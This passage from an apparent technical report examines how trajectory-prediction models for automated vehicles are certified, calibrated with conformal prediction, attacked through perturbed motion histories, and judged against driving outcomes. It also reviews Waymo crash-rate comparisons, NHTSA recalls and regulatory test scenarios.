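In the constant-velocity example, such a bound is very tight. A tester who may shift two positions sideways by 0.2 m each can make a change with a total length of $\sqrt{0.2^2+0.2^2}$, or 0.283 m. With $R$ and $\sigma$ both set to 0.283 m, the noisy forecasts at three seconds have a standard deviation of 2.61 m, so the certified limits are 2.61 m to either side, compared with a true worst case of 2.60 m. The bound is this tight because the model is linear. A neural network's noisy forecasts can vary in ways that no single small change would produce, so its bound will usually be looser.

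Bahari and colleagues' other version uses the mean of the noisy forecasts instead of the median, and its bound depends on the full range of possible forecasts. If that range is 20 m, the forecast is in the middle of it and $R$ is half of $\sigma$, the certified limits are 3.8 m to either side, even if all the noisy forecasts are identical.

The choice of noise level $\sigma$ trades accuracy on clean inputs against robustness. With little noise, the smoothed model forecasts much like the original, but its bounds are wide. More noise tightens the bounds but makes the forecasts less accurate. Bahari and colleagues point out that with infinite noise the model gives the same forecast for every input, so it is perfectly robust but useless. They reduce the loss of accuracy by filtering the noisy paths before the model uses them. They also propose reporting a certified ADE, the highest ADE possible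 within the bounds, because ordinary ADE assumes perfect input.

The limit $R$ applies to the whole history at once, so it can look looser than it is. Shifting all nine past positions by 10 cm gives a change with a Euclidean length of 30 cm. The bound also covers jagged changes that no pedestrian or car could make, so it may be much wider than the worst case among realistic paths.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *TrajRS*, certify something slightly different, namely that the error stays below a chosen threshold. If a share $p$ of the noisy inputs, more than half, lead to acceptable forecasts, the certified radius is

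$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

If $\sigma$ is 0.3 m and 99% of the forecasts are acceptable, $R$ is 0.70 m. In practice, the method uses a cautious estimate of $p$ based on a limited number of noisy samples.

The thresholds they needed were loose. For one pedestrian in a standard recording, they tried to certify that essentially all of a model's predicted paths would stay within a given ADE over 4.8 seconds. With a threshold of 2 m, they could certify Trajectron++ to a radius of 0.73 m, about the most that 1,000 samples can prove at that noise level. They could not certify AgentFormer or another model, MemoNet, at 2 m at all. At 3 m, the radii for these two were 0.25 m and 0.17 m. By comparison, the models' average best-of-20 error on such recordings is only 0.2 to 0.3 m. (That is an easier test, because it scores only the closest path.)

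Smoothing had mixed effects on clean accuracy in these tests. MemoNet's error rose from 0.21 m to 0.59 m with the strongest noise, while AgentFormer's fell from 0.28 m to 0.14 m with the weakest. Zhang, Jin and colleagues attribute such improvements to a later step that groups the many noisy forecasts into 20 representative paths, so the improvements don't show that noise itself makes a model more accurate.

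These certificates are mainly useful for testing, because they rely on the recorded future, which a vehicle on the road doesn't yet know. TrajRS measures the distance to that future, and Bahari and colleagues use it to pick the closest of several predicted paths. The certificates also apply only to the smoothed model, so a developer who certifies that model and then installs the original has no guarantee.

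### Conformal prediction

Certification bounds how far a forecast can move when its input changes, but the original forecast may be wrong. Conformal prediction instead gives a region that contains the road user's true future position with a chosen probability. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) applies it to forecasts used in planning, and notes that the method makes no assumptions about the model or the shape of the error distribution.

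The usual procedure, split conformal prediction, needs a set of $n$ calibration scenes that played no part in training. The evaluator computes the model's error in each scene and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For a failure probability $\eta$, the radius of the region is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\eta)\rceil$$

With 99 calibration scenes and a failure probability of 10%, the radius is the 90th smallest error. A circle of that radius around a new forecast has at least a 90% chance of containing the true position if the new scene comes from the same kind of traffic as the calibration scenes. A hostile driver breaks this condition, so the guarantee doesn't cover attacks.

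The 90% coverage is an average over scenes. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) gives the example of pedestrians crossing a street at night, some of whom are drunk. If one in ten is drunk, a method can reach 90% by always covering the sober pedestrians and never the drunk ones. The radius is also nearly the same as the 90% quantile of the errors, so it shares that quantile's weakness as a measure of large errors.

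Coverage can also be averaged over possible calibration sets. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) repeats the calibration 1,000 times on nuScenes. Average coverage reaches the 90% target, but only 55.4% of the individual calibrations do. A developer who calibrates once would therefore have about a 45% chance of falling short, though perhaps only slightly. Stricter methods make a shortfall less likely but need larger prediction regions.

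The size of the region depends heavily on the method:

- A circle is a poor fit for a car, whose position is usually less certain along the road than across it. *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (2023) fits other shapes to the errors and reduces the area by 68.9% at the same 90% target, so the circle was more than three times as large as necessary.
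- Covering a whole path is harder than covering one moment. In *Conformal Trajectory Prediction with Multi-View Data Integration in Cooperative Driving* (2024), one method covers 80% of whole paths, exactly as intended, while another covers 97% with regions almost 200 times as large.

Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, express the looseness in more practical terms. They certified the ego vehicle's clearance, which is its smallest distance from any other road user over four seconds. They used 300 recorded drives from nuPlan, half of them for calibration. Their method subtracts a correction from the planner's predicted clearance, based on how much such predictions have overestimated the real clearance.

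When the expected clearance came from a single forecast, the correction was 1.43 m for 90% coverage and 3.66 m for 95%. At the 95% level, a plan with an expected clearance of 3 m would therefore have no guarantee of avoiding contact. Only 40.7% of the test plans had that guarantee.

Using a more cautious forecast reduced the corrections to 0.03 m and 0.24 m. Chang and Ahmed sampled many possible futures and averaged the worst 10% or 30% of the resulting clearances, which is CVaR applied to one plan's possible outcomes instead of to a set of test scenes. The expected clearance already included most of the caution, so the smaller correction doesn't mean that the forecasts were accurate to 3 cm. But the bounds were more useful, and at least 84% of plans now got a guarantee at the 95% level.

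A guarantee that holds on average across several cities can fail in one of them. When each city was calibrated separately, with the single forecast and a 90% target, the correction was 0.15 m in Pittsburgh and 2.70 m in Singapore. A vehicle in Singapore that used the pooled correction of 1.43 m would probably have fallen short of 90%, even though the three cities together met the target. Each city had only 50 calibration drives, so a few bad forecasts can account for much of this difference, and Chang and Ahmed do not treat it as a ranking of the cities. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) also finds larger errors in complex traffic and recommends separate calibration for each type of scenario. This approach requires enough recordings of each type, which is hardest to achieve for the most dangerous types because they have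 the fewest recordings.

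## From prediction errors to collisions

A large displacement error for a distant car can be harmless, while a small one for a car merging from a slip road can lead to a crash. Replacing the average error with the worst-case error doesn't solve this problem, because a search that maximises ADE finds the forecast with the largest error, which may not be the most dangerous.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

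Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*, proposed giving more weight to prediction errors that affect the automated vehicle's plan. In their example, a driver next to the automated vehicle is about to turn right. Two forecasts are equally far from the driver's true path, but only one makes the automated vehicle change its plan and take evasive action.

Ivanovic and Pavone evaluate forecasts using a cost function, a formula that penalises a plan for things like ending far from the goal or passing close to other road users. They reject directly comparing the plan a planner makes from the forecasts with the one it makes from the true futures, because the result would depend on the planner. Developers use different planners, but many of these can minimise the same cost function. The weights of its terms come from recorded driving, on the assumption that the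 recorded drivers were at least roughly minimising it.

The sensitivity $g_a$ is the size of the gradient of this cost with respect to the forecast positions of road user $a$. It is large if a small shift in that forecast would change the cost a lot. The planning-informed error for a scene with a set $A$ of road users is then

$$\text{PI-Metric} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A} f(a,g)\cdot \text{Metric}(\hat{s}_a, s_a), \qquad f(a,g) = 1 + \frac{g_a}{\sum_{a'} g_{a'}}$$

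where "Metric" can be ADE, FDE or another error measure. This $f$ is one of several weightings they suggest.

Suppose the ego vehicle has two neighbours, a distant car with 1% of the total sensitivity and a merging car with 99%. Their weights are then 1.01 and 1.99. The table compares two prediction models, assuming for simplicity that the sensitivities are the same for both models.

| | Model A | Model B |
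|---|---|---|
| Error for the distant car (m) | 5 | 0.5 |
| Error for the merging car (m) | 1 | 3 |
| Plain mean (m) | 3.00 | 1.75 |
| Planning-informed mean (m) | 3.52 | 3.24 |
| Mean weighted by sensitivity alone (m) | 1.04 | 2.98 |

Model B is much worse for the car that matters, yet it ranks first on the planning-informed mean. The formula adds 1 to each share, so every weight is between 1 and 2, and a large harmless error can outweigh a smaller dangerous one. Weighting by sensitivity alone puts A first, but it gives almost no weight to the distant car, which may matter a few seconds later.

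Ivanovic and Pavone tested the idea in a simple simulation in which the ego vehicle has to avoid a head-on collision. They compared two forecasts with exactly the same ADE and FDE. One veers into the ego vehicle's path and has a sensitivity of 0.90, while the other steers away and has a sensitivity of 0.21. The true future has a sensitivity of 0.57. They used the weight $1+\max(0,\,g_a-g_{\text{true}})$, which is 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. (They report that the first scores 25% higher, but these weights make it 33% higher.)

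This choice of weight has a serious safety flaw: it gives an extra penalty to false alarms but not to missed hazards. The forecast in which the oncoming car steers away makes that car look less dangerous than it is, yet gets no extra penalty. Weighting by share of sensitivity has a similar flaw because it uses the sensitivity at the forecast position. A merging car wrongly forecast to stay on the slip road has little influence on the plan, so the error gets little weight. One remedy would be to use the absolute difference $|g_a-g_{\text{true}}|$, which in the head-on example would give the missed hazard a weight of 1.36 and the false alarm 1.33.

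Cao and colleagues used planning-aware measures of this kind to evaluate AdvDO, their attack, which works through acceleration and steering. The stronger version of the attack raised plain ADE by 70% to 85% across four models, but planning-aware ADE by only 40% to 53%. The search maximised plain ADE, so some of the error it added apparently had little effect on the ego vehicle's plan.

### Braking for a lane change that never happens

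Zhang and colleagues examined how the ego vehicle reacts to a few of their attacks. In their main case, another car drives straight ahead in the next lane. The attack shifts that car's past positions by up to 0.5 m over three seconds, and the forecast then shows it crossing into the ego vehicle's lane. The ego vehicle, following the planning rules of Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo, tries to stop before the crossing point. This would require a deceleration of 12 m/s², which is more than the software allows in normal driving and probably more than the tyres could deliver. A car following closely might hit the ego vehicle from behind.

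In one further case, the attack hides a real lane change, and in another, a car ahead seems to brake but doesn't. The errors are average deviations in the direction of the attack.

| Attack | Error before (m) | Error after (m) | Effect on the ego vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake lane change | 0.18 | 1.27 | Plans to brake at 12 m/s² |
| Hidden lane change | 0.61 | 1.22 | Detects the lane change 2.5 s late |
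| Fake braking | 0.22 | 2.99 | Slows down |

The largest error may not be the most dangerous. In the first two cases, the error is well below 1.85 m, the threshold above which Zhang and colleagues expected an error to affect driving decisions. But at 15 m/s, a 2.5-second delay means the ego vehicle travels 37.5 m before it starts to respond. The fake braking produces more than twice the error, but its effect depends on the gap between the cars. With a gap of about 10 m, the ego vehicle would slow down to avoid a collision that would not have happened.

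The braking also doesn't rise in proportion to the error. After retraining with augmented and smoothed data, the error in the first case fell by 28%, to 0.91 m, but the required deceleration halved to 6 m/s². A slightly smaller sideways error can move the crossing point much further away, and a vehicle with speed $v$ that must stop within distance $d$ needs a deceleration of $v^2/2d$. At 15 m/s, that is 12 m/s² for a crossing point 9.4 m ahead and 6 m/s² for one 18.8 m ahead.

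None of these cases ended in a collision, and the 12 m/s² was calculated from the planning rules, not measured on a car. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a fake lane change with the full Apollo 6.0 software in a simulator, and the simulated vehicle braked. The three chosen cases show that such outcomes are possible, but not how often an attack would cause them.

### Collisions with and without replanning

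Cao and colleagues counted the outcomes of their attack over 150 nuScenes scenes, using two planners. The rule-based planner follows the centre of its lane. The other samples a range of paths and optimises its motion along them, so it can swerve.

Each planner drove in two settings. In the first, the ego vehicle made one six-second plan and followed it to the end. Cao and colleagues call this open-loop, although the vehicle drives the plan instead of only having it scored. In the second, closed-loop setting, the vehicle made a new plan every half second. The other road users replayed their recorded or altered paths in both settings.

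| Outcome in 150 scenes | Single plan | Replanning |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based planner: collisions | 26 | 12 |
| Optimising planner: collisions | 10 | 7 |
| Optimising planner: leaves the road | 43 | 23 |

The optimising planner has fewer collisions but often leaves the road, which the rule-based planner can't do. If both collisions and leaving the road count as failures, the optimising planner fails in at least 43 scenes with a single plan, compared with 26 for the rule-based planner. Anyone who cares about both would therefore choose the wrong planner if they compared only collisions.

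Replanning helps because the ego vehicle drives only the first half second of each plan. Suppose a forecast wrongly predicts that a car will leave the ego vehicle's lane, and the ego vehicle plans to speed up into the space. Half a second later the car is still there, and the planner can use the car's new position. Without replanning, the ego vehicle keeps accelerating towards the car for six seconds.

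The lower counts may also come from a weaker attack. In the replanning tests, a single altered path had to spoil six forecasts in a row, which is harder than spoiling one, as Zhang and colleagues' three-second attacks showed. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the drop from 26 to 12 comes from replanning. For the optimising planner, the drop from ten to seven could easily be chance.

Replayed traffic makes the collision counts harder to interpret. In one published example, the attack makes the ego vehicle stop and the car behind hits it. That car was replaying its recorded path and could not brake, but a real driver might have. Replay can also understate the danger, since a real driver might swerve to avoid the stopped vehicle and hit someone else, and a real attacker could respond to the ego vehicle's actions. Cao and colleagues also give no collision count without the attack,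 although a planner in replayed traffic can have collisions even on unaltered data.

Even so, most of the attacks didn't cause a crash. With replanning, the ego vehicle collided in 5% to 8% of the scenes.

### Prediction error and driving performance

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested whether prediction models with lower displacement error produce better driving when connected to a planner. They used eight models, from constant velocity to neural networks that use maps. They connected each model to two planners in a traffic simulator and ran 50 drives per model in each experiment. One planner, RVO, chooses a speed that avoids the forecast paths. The other, DESPOT, searches through many possible futures before acting. The driving score averages safety, speed and smoothness. They measured safety by counting how often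 another road user came within 1 m, because DESPOT rarely had real collisions.

Errors on a fixed dataset had no significant correlation with this score, although the dataset came from the same simulator. With DESPOT, the vehicle even tended to drive better when its prediction model had larger errors. Tran and colleagues attribute most of the mismatch to the "dynamics gap". In a recording, other road users respond to the recorded ego vehicle, but a vehicle that uses a different prediction model drives differently, and the traffic around it responds differently. For example, if the recorded car waited at a junction and a cyclist rode on, the recording can't show whether the cyclist would have stopped for a car that went first.

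They therefore measured the prediction errors again while each model controlled the simulated vehicle, and these errors correlated much better with the driving score. The table shows how much this and other changes moved the correlation towards −1, where lower error would always go with better driving. The last row is apparently the distance between −1 and the original correlation.

| Change in how error is measured | RVO | DESPOT |
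|---|---|---|
| Measured while the model drives | 0.77 | 1.16 |
| Several paths per road user | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Only road users that may affect the plan | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Total gap | 1.00 | 1.65 |

Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch for RVO and 70.3% for DESPOT. The changes overlap and add up to more than the total, so these percentages aren't shares of a whole. If the last row has been read correctly, the correlation with DESPOT went from about +0.65 to −0.51. With eight models, a correlation must be stronger than about ±0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the DESPOT result is weak even after the change.

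A simple version of Ivanovic and Pavone's idea, which counts only the road users that may affect the plan, helped much less than measuring errors in the loop. However, someone who has already run a model in a simulator can look at the driving directly, so the in-loop error is useful mainly for explaining a bad drive.

Tran and colleagues also found that the variance of a model's errors correlated only weakly with its driving score. This is only indirect evidence against reporting tail errors, because variance also includes moderate errors and 50 randomly chosen drives would contain few dangerous scenes.

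The time a model needs for each forecast clearly affected DESPOT's driving. DESPOT uses many forecasts while it compares plans, so a slow model leaves it less time to find a good plan. The table shows DESPOT's driving scores in real time and with 30 times as long to plan in the simulator.

| Model | Time per forecast (s) | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 | 0.753 | 0.761 |
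| Constant acceleration | 0.001 | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM | 0.010 | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (neural network with map) | 0.024 | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 | 0.526 | 0.692 |

The constant-velocity model clearly outperforms HiVT in real time, but it loses most of this lead when there is ample computing time. Neither average nor worst-case ADE accounts for computing time. Faster computers would presumably reduce the model's real-time lead.

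The second study, *Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2026), compares scenes instead of models. It ran a planner with each of three neural prediction models through 9,059 nuScenes scenarios and checked whether the vehicle drove worse where the forecasts were worse. Across six versions of ADE and FDE, larger errors went with better driving scores, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.42. Larger errors also went with fewer collisions, but that correlation was never stronger than 0.12.

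This doesn't mean that wrong forecasts improve driving. On a fast, open road, cars cover more ground, so the errors in metres grow, and the ego vehicle also makes quick progress. The results fit this explanation, since errors were larger in the scenes where the vehicle was more efficient. Still, they show that an evaluator can't use displacement error to pick out the scenes where this planner will drive badly.

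Da and colleagues propose a score that depends on how critical the scene is:

$$\text{Score} = P_c\cdot \text{GAD} + (1-P_c)\cdot(-\text{ADE})$$

$P_c$ is a neural network's estimate of the probability that the scene is critical, and GAD measures the area over which the forecast paths spread. The score rewards accuracy in calm scenes and coverage of many possible futures in critical ones. It correlates with the driving score in the right direction, but the correlation is still weak, at 0.18 to 0.27. Even 0.27 accounts for only about 7% of the variation between scenes. Its correlation with collisions is −0.11 to −0.16.

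### Over-cautious planning

Rewarding a wide spread of forecasts has a drawback, because a planner that guards against every possible motion may be unable to drive. Suppose the ego vehicle needs to merge into a lane where cars travel at 10 m/s, 25 m apart. After three seconds, each car could be anywhere in a 37.5 m stretch, as in the earlier example of braking and accelerating from this speed. These stretches overlap, so the planner treats the whole lane as blocked and the ego vehicle never merges. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

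Da and colleagues' results are weak evidence of the same effect. The vehicle's efficiency was strongly negatively correlated with the spread of the forecasts for two of the three prediction models (−0.62 for MTR and −0.78 for Wayformer), but slightly positively correlated for the third, AutoBot. Wider forecasts were associated with slightly fewer collisions for Wayformer and AutoBot, and slightly more for MTR. Differences between scenes may again explain part of this, since forecasts spread out most at junctions, where vehicles drive slowly anyway.

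Needless braking can also cause crashes, as in the rear-end collision in Cao and colleagues' test. Suppose that one hard stop in 1,000 leads to a rear-end crash, and that this crash does as much harm as the one the braking is meant to prevent. Braking then reduces harm only when the chance of a real conflict is above one in 1,000, even if it always works. A planner that treats every possible conflict as certain will brake even when the chance is far lower. A better planner needs accurate probabilities for each possible future, but neither displacement error nor a worst-case search measures whether the model's probabilities are right.

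Tests of driving also have to reward progress, because a car can avoid collisions by staying parked. If defending a model against attacks leads to fewer collisions, an evaluator should check whether the vehicle still reaches its destination in a reasonable time.

### Systems without a separate forecast

End-to-end systems turn camera images directly into a path for the ego vehicle and need not output forecasts of other road users. When they don't, testers cannot compute ADE for a neighbouring car and have no separate motion history to alter. They can still evaluate the ego vehicle's own path, so a worst-case test measures how badly the vehicle drives when the scene is difficult or when someone alters it.

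Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *RiSE-Drive*, describe a system that takes risk into account when it chooses a path. It builds on DrivoR, an earlier end-to-end system that proposes a set of paths and drives the one with the highest score. RiSE-Drive estimates how each of 64 candidate paths would turn out under four possible future conditions, and predicts ten quantiles of the outcome. It then ranks the paths by

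$$J = \mu - 0.5\,(\mu - \text{CVaR}) - 0.1\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean outcome, CVaR is the mean of the worst 20% of outcomes, and $\sigma$ is the spread across the four conditions. Suppose one path has eight predicted quantiles of 0.95 and two of 0.20, while another has ten of 0.78. The first has the higher mean, 0.80, but its CVaR is only 0.20. Leaving out the $\sigma$ term, $J$ is 0.50 for the first path and 0.78 for the second, so the system takes the second.

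The four future conditions partly replace a forecast. But they are lists of numbers inside the network, not paths on a map, so nobody can compare them with what the other road users did.

Zhao and colleagues tested the system on NAVSIM, which runs the chosen path in a short simulation and scores its safety, progress and comfort. NAVSIM's second version includes a set of hard scenes with two stages. The system plans first from real camera images, then from artificial images rendered as if the vehicle had ended up in slightly different places. The final score gives more weight to the places closest to where the first plan would have led. The last two columns of the table are for the second stage.

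| System | Ordinary scenes, overall | Hard scenes, overall | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 83.8 | 23.1 | 77.7 | 85.1 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 | 24.2 | 82.1 | 85.1 |
| DrivoR | 93.1 | 48.3 | 90.2 | 70.0 |
| RiSE-Drive | 94.2 | 51.3 | 91.5 | 68.7 |

On ordinary scenes, RiSE-Drive scores close to the human drivers' 94.8. The overall score on hard scenes uses more criteria, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. But the collision score is available for both sets, and RiSE-Drive's falls from 99.5 on ordinary scenes to 91.5 in the second stage of the hard scenes.

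The four systems rank in the same order on ordinary and hard scenes, whereas some prediction models switched order under attack. But the gaps between their ordinary scores are a poor guide to the gaps on hard scenes. DiffusionDrive scores about halfway between LTF and DrivoR on ordinary scenes, but barely above LTF on hard ones. The two systems that avoid the most collisions also make the least progress.

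Taking the worst outcomes into account produced only part of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues added the components one at a time to a simplified DrivoR, the score on hard scenes rose from 45.6 to 51.3. The last step, ranking by risk, contributed 0.7 of these 5.7 points.

HUGSIM is a closed-loop test in which the system drives through photorealistic reconstructions of real scenes, and its actions change what the cameras show next. LTF and UniAD, another end-to-end system, are almost tied on ordinary NAVSIM scenes (83.8 and 83.4), but UniAD is well ahead in HUGSIM (32.7 against 23.7). RiSE-Drive averages 39.5 in HUGSIM and DrivoR 35.7. HUGSIM sorts its scenarios into four levels of difficulty, but RiSE-Drive scores higher on the "extreme" level (39.2) than on the "hard" one (22.7). Four of the five systems that Zhao and colleagues compare do better on "extreme" than on "hard", so these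 labels are no more reliable than the definitions of hard scenes in prediction research.

NAVSIM's altered scenes are samples of plausible situations, not the result of a search for the worst one. Its scores are therefore more like those from a test with random noise than those from an adversarial test. Mohan and colleagues' gradient attack was closer to a worst-case search, but it altered a list of numbers, not camera images. For a system that uses only images, a tester who moves another car by 20 cm also has to render the change convincingly for every camera. A rendering fault could cause a failure that the movement alone would not.

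These tests score the driving directly, so they don't rely on the weak link between prediction error in metres and harm, but they make failures harder to explain. After a crash with a modular system, an engineer can check whether perception missed the other car, prediction forecast the wrong path for it, or the planner failed to act on a correct forecast. With an end-to-end system, the engineer has to experiment, for example by rendering the scene again without the other car and checking whether the chosen path changes.

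## Rare situations in robotaxi safety records and regulation

Simulations can only estimate how a vehicle will drive, but robotaxis now have a long record on public roads. Waymo's cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers. But since late 2025, Waymo has had to recall their software because they drove into floodwater, moved off too early behind stopped school buses and entered freeway construction zones at speed. These are failures of whole systems, and few, if any, have been shown to be prediction errors. Still, as with prediction benchmarks, a good average can coexist with bad results in unusual scenes.

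### Crash rates compared with human drivers

In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, published an independent comparison of crash rates for Waymo's cars and human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted 64 crashes in the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver between 2021 and 2024. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same four urban areas (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%).

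Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* puts the reduction at roughly 65% and dates it to last year. Teoh and colleagues report no such overall figure, and their data end in 2024, so 68% is the figure to use.

The hard part of the comparison was deciding what counts as a crash. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the description of each incident, judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, and counted doubtful cases as crashes. The table shows how much the crash rate depends on which incidents are counted. The rates in the first and last rows follow from the counts in those rows.

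| Waymo incidents included | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly worth reporting | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly worth reporting | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All driverless incidents in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

The last row is not a fair comparison, because human drivers seldom report a scraped bumper. Dividing the reported incidents by mileage would make Waymo's cars appear to crash more often than human drivers do.

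Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities through June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. For crashes with any injury, it adjusts the human rate upwards because about 32% of them go unreported. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

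The overall reduction in injury crashes is about the same in both sources, 81% and 82%, but the underlying crash rates are very different. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo cars (IIHS) | Human drivers (IIHS) | Waymo cars (Waymo) | Human drivers (Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.25 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco | 0.31 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 0.39 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
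| Austin | 0 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| All cities | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Waymo's rate for its own cars is higher because it counts every alleged injury, whereas Teoh and colleagues left out cases such as a person who complained of pain and then left the scene. The rates for human drivers differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo's is more than five times the IIHS figure. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of only about 1.5. Most of the rest is probably due to location, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and Waymo's gives more weight to the busy streets its cars use. Waymo's weighting seems fairer in principle, but it makes the San Francisco result depend heavily on a statistical adjustment.

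The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on very few events. Waymo's percentages imply about three such crashes, against 58 expected from human drivers. With only three events, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. An earlier edition of the same page, in which Waymo covered the miles through December 2025, gave 92%, which also works out at three crashes. The improvement since then therefore comes from additional miles without another confirmed serious crash. Waymo confirms these crashes from police reports and lists a case as "unknown" until it has one, so some recent crashes may be missing. (The 94% in many press reports is the figure Waymo (2026) gave for the miles through March.)

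Deaths are rarer still. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes, but the human rate would produce only about 1.1 in 50 million miles, so finding none is only weak evidence that robotaxis have a lower rate.

### Floods, school buses, construction zones and smoke

A US recall of robotaxi software usually involves updating the software without taking the vehicle to a garage. The manufacturer must file a notice with NHTSA describing the defect, and these notices are the best public evidence of what went wrong.

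The clearest case is Waymo's flood recall. On 20 April 2026, according to The Next Web (2026), an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed at a flooded section of road and then drove into the water. Nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping "in response to detecting a potentially untraversable flooded lane", so the car had detected the hazard but responded wrongly. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

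The school-bus recall is similar. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm and then moved off while the bus was still signalling. For the construction-zone recall of July 2026, Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars may have either given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway or failed to recognise the construction zone. Waymo suspended freeway driving after its cars went through such zones at speed, according to Transport Topics (2026).

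Other companies have had similar failures. Engadget reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they failed to identify smoke. One of them had driven into an active emergency.

The table matches each failure to a part of a modular system. These matches are inferences from the descriptions of the failures, because the companies have not published full technical explanations.

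| Scene | What went wrong | Part of the system |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | Car detected the water but did not stop | Planning |
| School bus | Car stopped, then moved off too early | Probably planning |
| Construction zone | Wrong priority among hazards, or zone not recognised | Planning or perception |
| Smoke | Smoke not identified | Perception |

No wrong forecast of another road user's path appears in these descriptions. A lower ADE, average or worst-case, would not have kept the car out of the water in San Antonio. The incidents therefore support testing whole vehicles in unusual scenes, but they are weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' narrower proposal about prediction accuracy.

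Prediction may have mattered more in a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. A Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who, according to CarPro, had run out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school. Teoh and colleagues describe her injuries as minor. A forecast based on her past motion would have had little data, because she was hidden until just before the impact. The question is whether the car should have expected a child to appear there and slowed down earlier. Federal investigators opened an inquiry, but that does not establish which part of the system, if any, was at fault.

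### NHTSA's letter on emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to the developers of driverless cars about what he called a clear pattern of interference with police and other first responders. Vehicles had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency" (NHTSA, 2026). He did not name any company or give the number of incidents.

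In the industry, an edge case is a situation so unusual that the developers did not plan for it. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* applies the term to the Fourth of July in San Francisco. Waymo's cars blocked junctions as more than 100,000 people left a fireworks show, and at least two of the cars drove over exploding fireworks.

Calling a scene an edge case affects whether a developer has to handle it before putting cars on the road. The developer can treat a failure in an edge case as bad luck and fix it afterwards, whereas the same failure in a scene that counts as normal driving suggests that the vehicle was not ready. The term "functional insufficiency" also suggests that the vehicle was not ready, because ISO 21448, an international standard for driving systems, uses it for hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design or its performance is inadequate.

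Whether a scene is rare also depends on how many miles the driver covers. If a car comes across an emergency scene once in a million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet one about every 83 years. Waymo's cars drove about 92 million miles in four cities in the first half of 2026, so the fleet would meet one roughly every two days. A developer could hardly call such a scene unforeseen, even though almost no individual trip would include one.

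The letter does not define a test, such as one for how far from a fire engine a car must stop. NHTSA asked developers to meet with the agency by the end of July and present their solutions. It said it would use its enforcement powers against those who left significant safety problems unresolved.

### How rules define the scenes to be tested

Regulators elsewhere have tried to define in advance which collisions a vehicle must avoid. UN Regulation No. 157, which took effect in 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and forbids them to cause collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". Its guidance concentrates on three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead brakes, or the vehicle ahead changes lane and reveals an obstacle.

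The guidance uses a model of a competent and careful driver to decide which collisions are preventable. This driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking at 0.774 times gravity. At 15 m/s, the model driver needs about 36 m to stop. If a car ahead changes lane and reveals a stationary vehicle 30 m away, braking alone cannot prevent the collision, so the guidance counts it as unpreventable. It would count as preventable if the stationary vehicle were 45 m away.

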